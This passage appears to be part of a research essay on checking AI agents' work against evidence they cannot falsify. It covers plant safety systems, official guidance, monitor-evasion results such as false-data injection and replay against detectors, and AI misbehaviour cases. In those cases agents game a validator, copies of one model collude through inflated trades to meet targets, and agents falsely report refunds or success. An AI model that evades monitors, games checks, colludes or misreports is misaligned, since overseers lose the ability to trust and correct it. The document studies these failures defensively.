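| Milk never gets hot enough | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 37 |
| Milk gets hot enough, but too briefly | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 31 |

The dairy has time to address only the worst event, in which the milk stays too cool while the display looks normal and no alarm sounds. The team maps the heating process and finds that an outside contractor can reach its controls remotely, so an adversary could use the contractor's access. The dairy then installs a standalone thermometer with its own display and no remote connection. Three times a day, a worker writes down its reading next to the one on the control screen. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, the worker immediately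 shuts down the process and calls a technician.

The laboratory lists this thermometer as a protection, but by Miller and Freeman's definition it is closer to a mitigation. Unheated milk keeps flowing until somebody compares the two readings. The plant processes 1,000 gallons an hour in a ten-hour shift, so with readings compared at the start, middle and end, up to 5,000 gallons could pass between checks. The thermometer provides a measurement the attacker can't reach, as in the second view. The counterpart of the float switch would be a device that automatically stopped cold milk.

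Oberhaus reports that a first trial with the utility Florida Power and Light succeeded and changed how the company ran its digital systems. The laboratory has since carried out more than 35 engagements with utilities and defence installations. This is the laboratory's own account, and it contains no estimate of the harm prevented, which would be hard to measure for events that almost never happen.

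### Why safety systems stand apart

A valve or a float isn't enough for some dangers, because the right response depends on several readings. For these, plants use a safety instrumented system. It still relies on readings, but whoever controls the ordinary equipment should not be able to alter them.

Keeping the safety system separate from the ordinary controls guards against a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes both fail. Suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both run on the same controller, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone changes its program so that the pressure rises and the shutdown doesn't work. That alone would cause an accident about once in 100 years.

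The 2026 attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic inside controllers. A separate safety system can limit this kind of loss, but separate hardware isn't enough if an intruder can reach the workstation that programs it, as happened with Triton. An agent that operates a plant should therefore have no access to the tools for changing the plant's safety system, even if it could help maintain that system.

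Some controllers have a physical mode switch. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies advise operators to set it to "run", which prevents anyone from changing the controller's program remotely. Staff should move it to another position only while they install an update, and then turn it back immediately. An AI agent working through a network can't turn the switch, even if it has every password.

Setting the switch to "run" locks in whatever program is already on the controller, so in July the agencies added a warning that staff should check the program first. If an attacker has already removed the alarm logic, the switch will protect the altered version. The switch also doesn't protect the operators' screens from falsification, since these usually run on other computers. And it doesn't block every harmful command, because operators still have to be able to change targets and start pumps while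 the program runs, and a person or agent with their access might misuse those commands.

The switch also relies on a person who can be misled. If the agent writes the updates, someone has to turn the switch each time it asks, and a false reading or untrue explanation may persuade them to do so. They can refuse, but the switch doesn't give them better evidence for deciding.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

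The main guidance on AI in such plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint publication of nine agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies hold humans responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can be unreliable and invent plausible false information.

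They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved in the decision. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest requiring a person to intervene when triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the state of the process. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before they switch.

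These measures depend on readings more than the relief valve does. A person who approves a command after looking at a false display adds little protection, and a threshold won't trigger a return to manual control if the reading it tests is false. CISA and its partners partly address this by recommending that staff learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear directly. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. A plant could then have a manual fallback that nobody is able to use.

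The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network, including by one-way transfer to business networks, without giving the AI system lasting access to the industrial network. This avoids the problem more completely, because an AI that only receives copies of the pressure readings can give bad advice or a false report but can't open a valve or alter the sensor. Such a design suits an agent that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, but not one that has to operate the generator.

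On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents in general, led by Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC. Under the guidance, organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Running a water plant would not count as low-risk. According to the trade publication TechInformed, organisations should start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving agents more autonomy.

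The newest is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI.) It covers incidents in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls. Its ten practices include securing the monitoring systems, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying that containment works before the agent resumes. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use such agents.

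All this guidance is voluntary. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition asked CISA in October for a binding directive on operational technology after attacks on hundreds of water systems. But the proposed rules would cover equipment owned by federal agencies, so they would not bind the local utilities that were attacked.

### Limits for software agents

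For a database server, the nearest equivalent to a spring-loaded valve is giving an agent only the permissions it needs. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to. With permission only to install approved patches, it could have done its job without being able to destroy the evidence.

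In a passage quoted by TinyFish, the same agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In the backup example, the company could have the agent restore the data to a new disk and leave the damaged disk and the original backup untouched. If the restore turned out to be false, engineers could start again. The restore stays reversible only if the agent has no permission to delete the originals.

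Delaying a step that can't be undone can help. According to the blog jcmunera.pages.dev, the May guidance recommends that organisations quarantine requests to delete logs and keep agents in environments where they can't write to logs. A company could similarly hold a request to delete an old backup for a week. If there were a 30% chance each day that someone would notice missing customer records, the chance that nobody had noticed after seven days would be 0.7⁷, or about 8%. But if everyone relied on the record count that the agent had falsified, the daily chance would be close to zero and the delay would achieve almost nothing.

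People also need a way to stop the agent that the agent can't alter. An agent has to identify itself to every system it uses, so revoking its identity everywhere at once would cut off its access. The blog says the guidance includes this ability. It works only if the agent doesn't control the system that issues and revokes identities. An administrator agent that could create itself a second account might carry on after losing the first. Stopping an agent can also be dangerous, for instance if it is halfway through moving a database or is the only thing keeping a pump running. CISA and its partners therefore ask for AI systems that can fail without disrupting critical operations, which requires planning before anyone needs to stop the agent.

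### What the limits cost and what they miss

The most obvious objection is that these limits remove much of the reason for using an agent. An agent that waits for a person to turn a switch or approve a deletion can't work unattended overnight, and in a fast process the wait may be unsafe. The limits may also weaken over time. In another example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access "to reduce friction", and an intruder later uses that access to change contracts and approve payments.

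A company can reduce the burden of strict limits by using them only to prevent its worst outcomes. Oberhaus describes how the laboratory helped a natural gas company study thousands of miles of pipeline and narrow the threat to power plants down to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. With strict limits there, the agent could have more freedom elsewhere. Miller and Freeman accept that a protection is sometimes impossible or undesirable, and that any design change can introduce new risks. For example, a float switch that sticks could cut off a town's water when nothing is wrong.

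A harder objection to answer is that such limits prevent only the harms someone foresaw. A team can easily miss a harm closely related to one it guards against. The dairy's thermometer is there to catch milk that never gets hot enough. In the event that scored 31, the milk reaches the right temperature but cools too soon, so the thermometer and the control screen might agree while bacteria survive. The team had thought of this event but set it aside for lack of time. It would presumably do worse with events it never listed, and an AI agent may find ways to cause harm that no engineer has considered. Broad limits, such as revoking all of an agent's access, work without a list of harms, but someone must first realise that something is wrong.

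Many digital harms also lack any physical quantity that a device could limit. A company can cap an agent's payments at $500 a day, so that a week of undetected theft costs at most $3,500. A similar cap wouldn't protect confidential data, because a single message might contain the whole customer list, and nobody can recall it once a stranger has read it. The company can withhold the list from the agent, but not if the agent's job is to restore the customer database.

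Even a perfect limit doesn't show whether the agent completed its task. The float switch stops the tank from overflowing, but it never trips if the agent leaves the tank half empty and makes the display show it as full. Likewise, keeping the original backup prevents the data from being lost permanently, but it doesn't show whether today's restore worked. The company still needs a verifier, though it can tolerate a less reliable one. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes one restore in 200. If a false pass leads to the permanent loss of data worth $1 million, these errors cost an average of $5,000 per restore. If the original backup survives and a false pass costs only $10,000 in delay and repeated work, the average falls to $50.

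## How far a well-informed tamperer defeats these checks

A verifier's error rate of one in 200 applies to ordinary failed restores. An agent that knew which failures the verifier misses could produce one of those every time, raising the average loss per restore from $50 to $10,000, or from $5,000 to $1 million if the original backup were gone. A relief valve works equally well whatever the agent knows, but a check that relies on catching false readings must still work against an opponent who knows the detector. Control engineers have studied such opponents for years, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume the opponent can do.

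### Knowledge, reading access and control

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes attackers by what they know in advance about the process, its controller and its detector, by which readings and commands they can read during the attack, and by what they can change.

An eavesdropper can read data but can't disturb the process. A replay attacker must be able to read and change data, but doesn't need to know how the process works. A covert attacker disturbs the process and removes the effect from every reading, which requires full knowledge of the process and access to all the sensors and actuators.

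In what Teixeira and colleagues call a bias injection attack, the attacker needs only limited knowledge of the process and no information about its current state. A detector could in principle notice the attack, but the process may reach an unsafe state without an alarm. They found that most earlier research had assumed attackers with large resources and paid little attention to attacks like this.

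The same description applies to AI agents. The agent that restores the backup can read and change almost anything on its own server, but not what a second machine records. An agent that only receives copies of a plant's readings may know the plant very well and still be unable to falsify what the operators see.

### False readings that pass the power-grid check

The best-known result about informed attackers concerns power grids. A control centre can't measure the whole state of a grid directly, so it estimates the state from meters. In the simplified model that engineers often use,

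*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the state (here the voltage angle at each node of the grid), *e* is measurement error, and *H* is a matrix that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then calculates the overall size of the gap *z* − *Hx̂* and suspects bad data if this exceeds a threshold.

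Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that this check can't detect false readings that fit another possible state of the grid. If the readings change by *Hc*, the best-fitting state changes by *c*, and

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The gap stays the same however large *c* is. Suppose 5 units of power enter a junction and 2 and 3 units leave on two lines. If someone changes one reading, the sums no longer balance. But false readings of 6 in and 3 out on each line do balance, so a balance check can't detect them. Engineers had already developed methods for finding several related errors at once, but those methods relied on the same gap and missed the same kind of false readings.

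The attacker has to know *H* and alter the right meters. Liu and colleagues simulated five standard test grids, the largest with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. In every grid, controlling four meters was enough to cause some undetected error, because most nodes connect to only a few others. In the largest grid, an attacker could usually give one chosen part of the state a chosen false value by altering at most ten meters. Doing this for ten parts at once took between 55 and 140 meters.

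Attackers who couldn't choose their meters were less likely to succeed. If they controlled a random 30% of the meters, the chance that they could falsify any readings undetected was about 60% in the largest grid and 10% in the next largest. This supports keeping measurements out of an agent's reach, since the operator can decide which meters the agent can access.

A longer version of the paper by Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) gives more caveats about real grids. A grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in physically protected places, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of an attack based on it. These obstacles make the attack hard for an outsider, but the check is still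 vulnerable.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

The power-grid check examines each set of readings alone, so it ignores how the grid changes over time. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) compares such static monitors with dynamic ones, which also use the laws governing how a process changes. It defines an attack as undetectable if the process could have produced the same readings throughout while operating normally. This is the condition *O*(good) = *O*(bad) from the backup example, applied to a whole history of readings.

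For a linear process, let *x* now be the hidden difference between what the process is doing and what it appears to be doing. The attack is undetectable by a dynamic monitor if, at every moment,

*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu*,

0 = *Cx* + *Du*.

Here *u* is the attacker's interference, *B* describes which parts of the process it can affect, and *D* describes which sensors it can affect. As before, *A* describes how the process evolves and *C* describes what the sensors measure. In the first equation, the hidden difference must follow the laws of the process, apart from the attacker's direct effect on it. In the second, the difference and the falsification must cancel in every reading.

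A static monitor tests only whether the readings agree with one another at each moment. It can't detect someone who disturbs the process and leaves the sensors alone, because accurate readings of a disturbed process still agree. A dynamic monitor often can, and it is much harder to deceive because an attacker has to satisfy both equations continuously.

The sensors and actuators an attacker can reach determine whether the equations have a solution other than no hidden difference. For some sets of sensors and actuators they have no other solution, so no amount of knowledge or skill would make an attack through them undetectable in this sense. In a companion paper with the same title, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) design monitors that catch every detectable attack. Finding out which parts the attacker controls is harder. The calculations quickly become very large, and a monitor can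 identify every attack on *k* parts only if no attack on up to 2*k* parts is undetectable. The same doubling explains the rule that fewer than half of a set of identical sensors may be false.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also examined monitors that add test signals, such as the watermarks used against replay. They prove that adding a signal doesn't make an undetectable attack detectable, even when the attacker doesn't know the signal. In a linear process, the response to the watermark adds to everything else in the readings. A replayed recording can be caught because it lacks the response to the current watermark, but a falsification added to the live readings leaves that response in place. Some attacks are therefore harder to detect than replay, and a monitor that catches replay may still miss a better-informed attacker.

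These theorems assume an attacker who knows every parameter and the full state at every moment, and who has unlimited computing power. Hardly any real attacker would meet those conditions. The results set a limit on what a monitor can guarantee, but they don't predict how often anyone would reach that limit. Noise doesn't remove an undetectable attack, and it can help attackers by hiding small falsifications.

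### Damage before an alarm

A tamperer only needs to avoid detection until the damage is done. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated chemical reactor whose attacker knows how the process and its detector behave and can change the liquid-level readings. The false readings drift slowly away from the true level, and the controller responds by letting the level rise. The reactor overflows about 34 hours after the attack begins. A standard statistical test on the residuals raises no alarm before the level passes the safety limit.

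Azzam and colleagues suggest warning staff when such an attack could succeed, without trying to establish whether one is happening. Their software uses a model of the process and its detector to calculate whether someone could move the plant from its current state to an unsafe one without setting off an alarm. It also estimates how close the plant might already be to danger if the readings were false. An alarm based directly on the reported level would miss this danger because the attacker has changed that level.

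In simulations of a standard model chemical plant, the warnings came well before an undetected attack could cause damage, which would give staff time to take safety measures and save data that the attack might destroy. Like Urbina and colleagues' measure of undetected harm, this method assumes that the attacker knows the detector, so an attacker can't defeat it with that knowledge alone. But a warning isn't evidence of tampering, and a plant that normally runs close to its limits might produce so many warnings that staff stop responding. Engineers also have to do considerable work to set up the calculation for each plant.

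### Detectors that learn normal behaviour from data

Many newer detectors learn from records of normal operation instead of using equations for the process. This saves engineering work but leaves it unclear what they have learned. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four of these detectors on data from real and simulated water systems.

The attacker in these tests did not know the physics of the process or the alarm thresholds, but could watch normal readings and then alter some or all of the readings on their way to the detector. The test data already contained attacks on the process, and the researchers falsified readings only while those attacks were under way. They measured recall, the share of attack data that the detector flags. The table shows the results when the attacker could falsify every reading the detector used.

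| What the detector examines | Recall without falsified readings | Recall with constant false readings | Recall with replayed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's pattern over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules that link many sensors and actuators | 0.47 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One pressure sensor, predicted from its own past | 0.28 | 0.00 | below 0.01 |
| Three sensors together, each at two different times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

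Three of the detectors failed against constant false readings, which didn't resemble a working process. Constant values are common in normal operation, so the detectors had learned to accept them. The constant readings gave the rule-based detector no event to trigger a rule. Its recall also fell to about 0.01 when the attacker controlled only 4 of the 43 signals.

The fourth detector did much better because it compared several sensors and checked how they changed. Without either of these features, the retrained detector also failed against constant readings. Replay defeated the full version when the attacker controlled all three sensors, but recall fell only to 0.77 when the attacker controlled two. One accurate reading therefore preserved most of the detector's value, although the data came from a simulator with only three sensors.

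These results are less damaging to physics-based checks in general than they may seem. Erba and Tippenhauer left out detectors built from explicit equations. The third detector in the table is autoregressive, a type that did worse than state-space models in Urbina and colleagues' power-grid simulation. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of the detectors, and they couldn't reproduce the published results for the rule-based one on its original data. They add that a human operator would easily spot these false readings, which is reassuring for a staffed control room but not for an automatic verifier that works overnight.

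### Newer detectors against informed falsifiers

Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, considered a falsifier who knows the monitor's model and alarm limits. One common statistic measures how far a set of readings departs from the usual correlations between sensors. In a simulated chemical plant with 52 sensor channels, someone who controls 22 of them can make an arbitrarily large falsification without changing this statistic. In a simulated wind farm with 14 channels, it takes control of 12.

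A second statistic measures how extreme the readings are within the usual pattern. Any falsification hidden from the first statistic affects the second, so a large enough one can't escape both, though smaller ones still can. The researchers therefore added a test that follows prediction errors over time. In theory, a constant offset always leaves a trace in this test, but the trace may be too weak to notice in time, and a varying offset may leave none. They describe detection of stealthy attacks as "materially improved, not solved".

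Their monitor is also meant to tell whether an alarm comes from a broken machine or from false data. In tests on records from real wind turbines with artificial attacks added, it recognised few of the replays and stealthy falsifications, even after training on examples of both. It recognised 94% of attacks that froze or blanked readings when its training data included that type, but only 10% when the researchers left that type out. A verifier trained on known kinds of tampering therefore can't be relied on to recognise new ones.

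In another test, the researchers took the readings from 36 attacks in each simulation and made exact copies labeled as genuine sensor faults. The classifier did no better than chance at telling the attacks from the faults, because their readings were identical. Ma and colleagues recommend sending such cases for review or getting other evidence, such as a maintenance record or a reading from an independent instrument.

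Chen, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Data-Driven Detection of Stealthy IA Attacks in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, report better results. Their detector learns how commands and readings normally relate and looks for changes. On a test rig with a two-jointed robot and a servo motor, it detected attacks that deceive older statistical tests, without adding a watermark. But the attacks came from four types fixed in advance, and the stealthiest were built to evade the older tests. The experiment shows that a new detector can catch attackers who prepared for earlier ones, but they may then adapt to it.

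Das and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the detection algorithm and the parameters of the process, but doesn't know the controller's rule and can't tamper with the actuators. Their guarantees therefore cover only a partly informed attacker, and they also assume limits on the attack's timing and strength.

The second energy meter in Tadj's simulated food plant, which was on a separate path, is the clearest example of a defence that held up against a falsifier who knew the detector. Across these studies, the most dependable improvements came from evidence the tamperer couldn't change. Better statistics also helped, but mostly by limiting how large or fast the falsification could be.

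### What a capable AI agent changes

In most of these studies, researchers designed the attacks. An AI agent trained to complete tasks might find attacks of its own, so applying these results to AI agents is partly inference.

One reason to expect agents to defeat the checks is that they may know more about the system than an outsider would. The grid attack is hard for an outsider because the current layout is confidential, but an agent that helps run the control centre would probably receive every update to it. The agent might also be able to read the detector's code and settings. Keeping the code and settings secret would help only partly, since three of the detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer tested failed against an attacker who knew neither the physics nor the thresholds.

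Training also gives an agent many chances to try falsifying evidence. If a falsification has a 1% chance of passing and failure isn't penalized, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly pass, and reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever worked. Meta's agent found a weakness in its judge this way. Training against a detector that reads activations might teach an agent to tamper without triggering it, just as penalties taught one model to hide its reasoning about cheating.

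Pasqualetti and colleagues' attacker knows everything, but even that attacker needs access to particular sensors and actuators. A company can decide what its agent can reach before the agent starts work, an advantage it doesn't have against an unknown intruder. If the agent can't access one reliable sensor that responds to the outcome, greater intelligence doesn't by itself let it change that sensor's reading. It would first have to get past the access controls or persuade someone to let it in.

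Failed attempts are also riskier in everyday use than in training. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and *q* of exposing the agent, and otherwise the agent can try again. Its chance of succeeding before anyone catches it is *p*/(*p* + *q*). With *p* at 1% and *q* at 20%, that is about 5%. If *q* is 0.1%, it rises to 91%. Erba and Tippenhauer's results suggest that early attempts can go wrong. Against two of the detectors, their first version of random false readings raised slightly more alarms than an unconcealed attack did.

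But an alarm exposes an agent only if somebody investigates it. At a plant with eight or nine false alarms a day, staff may mistake a failed attempt for another false alarm. An agent with a copy of the verifier could also practise where nobody would see its failures. However, one confirmed case could lead a company to withdraw every copy of the agent, because they all share the same training.

The published results suggest that an agent has the advantage when it controls every reading and can practise against the check, while defenders have the advantage when some relevant readings stay out of its reach and staff investigate failures. Many real deployments will probably fall between these cases, and the results don't show how quickly protection declines as an agent gains access or skill.

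An experiment could test verifiers against agents trained with full knowledge of the check. The agents would run a simulated plant or server and earn reward whenever the verifier passed their work. The researchers would keep a separate record of what happened, which neither the agents nor the verifier could read or change. They would vary how many readings the agents could alter and whether a failed attempt ended the run. As in Urbina and colleagues' comparison, the score would be the harm done before an alarm, with every verifier set to the same rate of false alarms.

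If undetected harm stayed small as training continued, even when the agents could alter most of the readings, that would strongly support checking readings against a model of the process. If it stayed small only when the agents couldn't alter certain readings, companies should spend their money protecting those readings. If it kept growing in both cases, companies would need physical limits or restricted permissions to prevent any outcome they couldn't accept.

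## Whether software and office work have anything like physical laws to check against

Most of the research on informed tamperers concerns tanks, reactors and power grids, which obey physical laws that an attacker can't change. AI agents mostly work on databases, inboxes and documents, where someone with the right permissions can change almost any record. The four views differ on how much this matters. Comparing readings with a model works only if something about the task is predictable, and there must be something to measure before measurements can be protected.

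### Rules that behave like laws

Accounting is probably the closest parallel. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. The balance of a cash account also follows a rule over time:

*B*(*k*+1) = *B*(*k*) + *I*(*k*) − *P*(*k*),

where *B* is the balance at the start of day *k*, *I* is the money received that day and *P* is the money paid out. The equation for the water level in a tank has the same form. A verifier can calculate what tomorrow's balance should be and compare it with the recorded one. There is no sensor noise, so a difference of even one cent means that something is wrong.

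Payments also leave records with outsiders. When a shop pays a supplier, the shop's bank records money leaving and the supplier's bank records money arriving. An agent that runs the shop's accounts controls neither record.

A file's history can be hard to rewrite in every place it is stored. Programmers keep past versions of their code in version control systems, which link the versions by hashes, as in a hash-chained log. An agent could rewrite the history on a server it administers, but the altered history would no longer match the copies on other people's computers.

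Rerunning code may be as dependable a check as a physical law. A program without random elements gives the same output for the same input on any sound computer, so an agent that falsifies a result can't change what the calculation produces elsewhere. The check works only if the second computer doesn't share the fault, which it could have with fast16.

Physical limits sometimes apply to software too. Suppose the backup in the earlier example is a compressed two-terabyte file on another machine. Sending it over a one-gigabit link takes more than four hours, so a report of a complete restore after ten minutes must be wrong, whatever the server's log contains. (A transfer that took long enough could still have delivered an unusable database.)

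### Why these rules are weaker than physics

Debits equal credits only because people and software enter them that way, whereas water conserves mass whether or not anyone measures it. If an agent adds a false debit of $500 and a false credit of $500, the books still balance, and the same is true for any amount. The power-grid check misses consistent false readings for the same reason. A bank statement can expose the false entries only because the agent doesn't write it.

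Accounting rules also leave room for choice. *FinBalance* (2026) is a set of invented accounting problems whose answers come from software that replays the ledger. Each problem has a single right answer only because its designers fixed the list of accounts, the accounting policy and the tax assumptions. For example, a shop that sells a two-year service plan for $240 might record all the income at once or $10 a month. The books balance either way, so a verifier has to know which policy the shop adopted.

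An agent may be able to change the rule it is supposed to apply, which it could not do to a physical relation such as the one between a tank's inflow and its water level. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a collection of crowdsourced examples of AI misbehaviour, includes an agent that had to audit a file of transactions and get its report past a validation program. The first audit found no anomalies, but the program required between five and seven. The agent fixed a real fault in the anomaly counter, but it also broadened the definition of an anomaly to include more transactions.

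Even accurate records kept by two separate firms can mislead. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. In one experiment, the agents running two rival roasters each had to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, the firms sold each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at about 60 times the market price, and each recorded $30,000 of revenue. The sales took place and the two sets of books agreed, but the revenue had no economic substance.

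This happened in all three runs with two copies of Astra, but in none of the three where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 managed the second firm, because Sonnet refused. A second record-keeper is therefore a good check only if it has no reason to go along with the first. Two other models accepted in most runs, so even using a different supplier's model may not protect against this.

Sugiura and colleagues also tested a net income target. Two copies of Astra again traded at inflated prices in all three runs. When the simulation revalued each firm's stock at market prices at the end, they did so in only one of three runs. The revaluation helped because it compared the books with prices outside them. The agents then tried to influence those prices, which they could do in a market of six firms. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, stopped the inflated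 trades.

### An agent reports a refund

Suppose a customer returns an $80 kettle to an online shop, and the shop's AI agent reports that it has refunded the money. The agent can write to the order database and request refunds from the payment processor, the company that handles the shop's card payments. At least five observations can help establish whether the customer got the money.

| Observation | Who can alter it | What it can show |
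|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent | What the agent claims |
| The shop's order database | The agent and the shop's administrators | That someone recorded a refund |
| The payment processor's record | The processor; the agent can request a refund but can't edit the record | That the processor accepted a refund for a certain payment |
| The customer's bank statement | The bank | That the money arrived |
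| The customer's answer | The customer, who may be mistaken, dishonest or relying on the agent's message | Whether the customer noticed the money |

These observations should be consistent with each other. The amount and order number in the database should match a refund in the processor's records. That refund should go to the card that paid for the kettle, and it shouldn't exceed the original payment. The customer's bank should then show a credit for the same amount.

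The shop's own bank account provides another check. Suppose the processor pays the shop once a day, after subtracting refunds and fees. If the day's sales were $5,000, other refunds were $300 and fees were $150, the shop should receive $4,470 if the kettle refund went through and $4,550 if it didn't. If an agent had added a false refund to the database, the deposit would be $80 more than the database implied.

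The verifier should get the processor's record directly from the processor, not from a copy on the shop's server. Card refunds can take several days, so on the first day the customer's bank may show nothing whether or not the agent made the refund. The verifier can rely on the processor's record at first and, if the customer agrees, check the bank later.

None of these relations shows that the customer was entitled to the refund. That may depend on a conversation about whether the kettle arrived broken, which is hard to turn into a rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested automatic rules for agents' actions, such as allowing payments only to listed recipients. Of the 22 runs with false alarms, 15 involved a user who had approved the recipient only in free text, which the list didn't reflect.

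### How well published checks work

False claims of this kind are common in simulations. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, 1,730 of which had failed. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. False claims of success accounted for 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the database.

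The figure was only 3% in telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the data include only one such setting, which may differ from the others in other ways. In a separate set of 1,879 failed runs, where agents did tasks in personal apps and recorded their own results, the agents recorded success in 75.8% of the runs.

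Reading the transcript is a poor way to catch these claims. Advani tried five language models as judges, with several kinds of instructions, and none had an AUROC above 0.65 on the customer-service runs. Confident closing messages seemed to sway their verdicts. A simple program using word statistics reached 0.83. When it flagged 10% of runs for review, it caught 72% of the false claims, though half its flags were wrong. But in a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20% to 25% of verdicts, for both the program and the judges. Advani recommends comparing the record directly with the state of the system when the stakes are high.

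In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) used retail tasks to test a verifier that read at most the last eight messages and had no database access. With the verifier, the share of runs that ended in an accepted failure fell from 57% to 21%. The table compares its errors with those of verifiers that had more evidence. Runs without a verdict count as not passed.

| Verifier | Evidence | Failed runs passed | Successful runs not passed |
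|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, retail service | Recent messages | 39% | 17% |
| Rosset and colleagues, two sets of web tasks | Screenshots and actions | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |
| Model-written scripts tested by Sun and colleagues on phone, desktop and scientific tasks | Machine state, read by a script written in advance | 17%, 26% and 22% | 15%, 22% and 28% |
| Sun and colleagues, same three sets | Machine state, explored before checking | 8%, 14% and 5% | 12%, 29% and 40% |

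The tasks differ, so not all the methods in the table can be ranked against each other, but the last two rows can be compared fairly. The scripts could read the same machine, but they sometimes checked the wrong place because nobody had explored the application first. In the phone tasks, Sun and colleagues also compared their full verifier with a screen-only version. Reading files and databases raised the share of runs with a verdict from 45% to 82%, and both versions had three false passes out of 41.

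Some of these apparent errors are mistakes in the reference answers. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of their 28 false passes on desktop tasks were successes that the official check had marked as failures. Correcting for those would reduce the false-pass rate from 14% to roughly 5%. People can also be unsure what counts as success. In one of Rosset and colleagues' datasets, agreement between human judges was only 0.53 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the judges changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure.

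Newer designs try to keep the agent's account from influencing the verdict. In *StateAct* (2026), the verifier receives the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or plan. It must find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a separate file the agent created. *ComponentBench* (2026) checks settings on web pages and hides the target values from the agent. If a task requires pressing a button such as "Apply", the settings pass only after the agent has pressed it.

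*Goal-Autopilot* (2026) proves that its system never reports success unless the agent has achieved the goal. The proof assumes that no check passes when its condition is false. An agent that could alter the data the checks read would break that assumption, so the proof doesn't cover falsified evidence.

The error rates in the table don't cover falsified evidence either. Most of these methods compare an agent's claim with the system it worked on, so they could catch an agent that forgot to issue a refund, but not one that also wrote a false refund into the database. To catch the false entry, the verifier would need the payment processor's record. A late check also can't undo an action by itself, and Zhang and colleagues point out that refunds and cancellations may stay in place after the verifier rejects a run.

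### Work without a second measurement

A refund is easy to check because several parties keep track of the money. The forum reviewer of Roger and colleagues' benchmark thinks nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks, but still thinks measurement tampering is important to work on.

Roger and colleagues think that for many tasks it is enough to measure concrete, short-term outcomes that are easy to check. Their example is an AI that runs a power plant. Its most likely serious failures include buying electricity to resell instead of generating it, or tampering with the meters, and both have measurable effects. Roger and colleagues expect such measurements to prevent most failures in which no single action is disastrous.

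They also accept that some work doesn't divide up this way. If people can recognise good AI safety research only once it is complete, an agent could avoid producing any, and even a perfect tampering detector would not catch this. The two sides disagree partly about how much important work is like this, but they also want measurements for different purposes. The reviewer asks whether anyone can measure success at a task, while Roger and colleagues mainly want to rule out certain failures. For example, a company could check that an agent advising it on a new market used real sales figures and took no payment from a supplier. The company still couldn't tell whether the advice was good, because no second company in the same position did the opposite.

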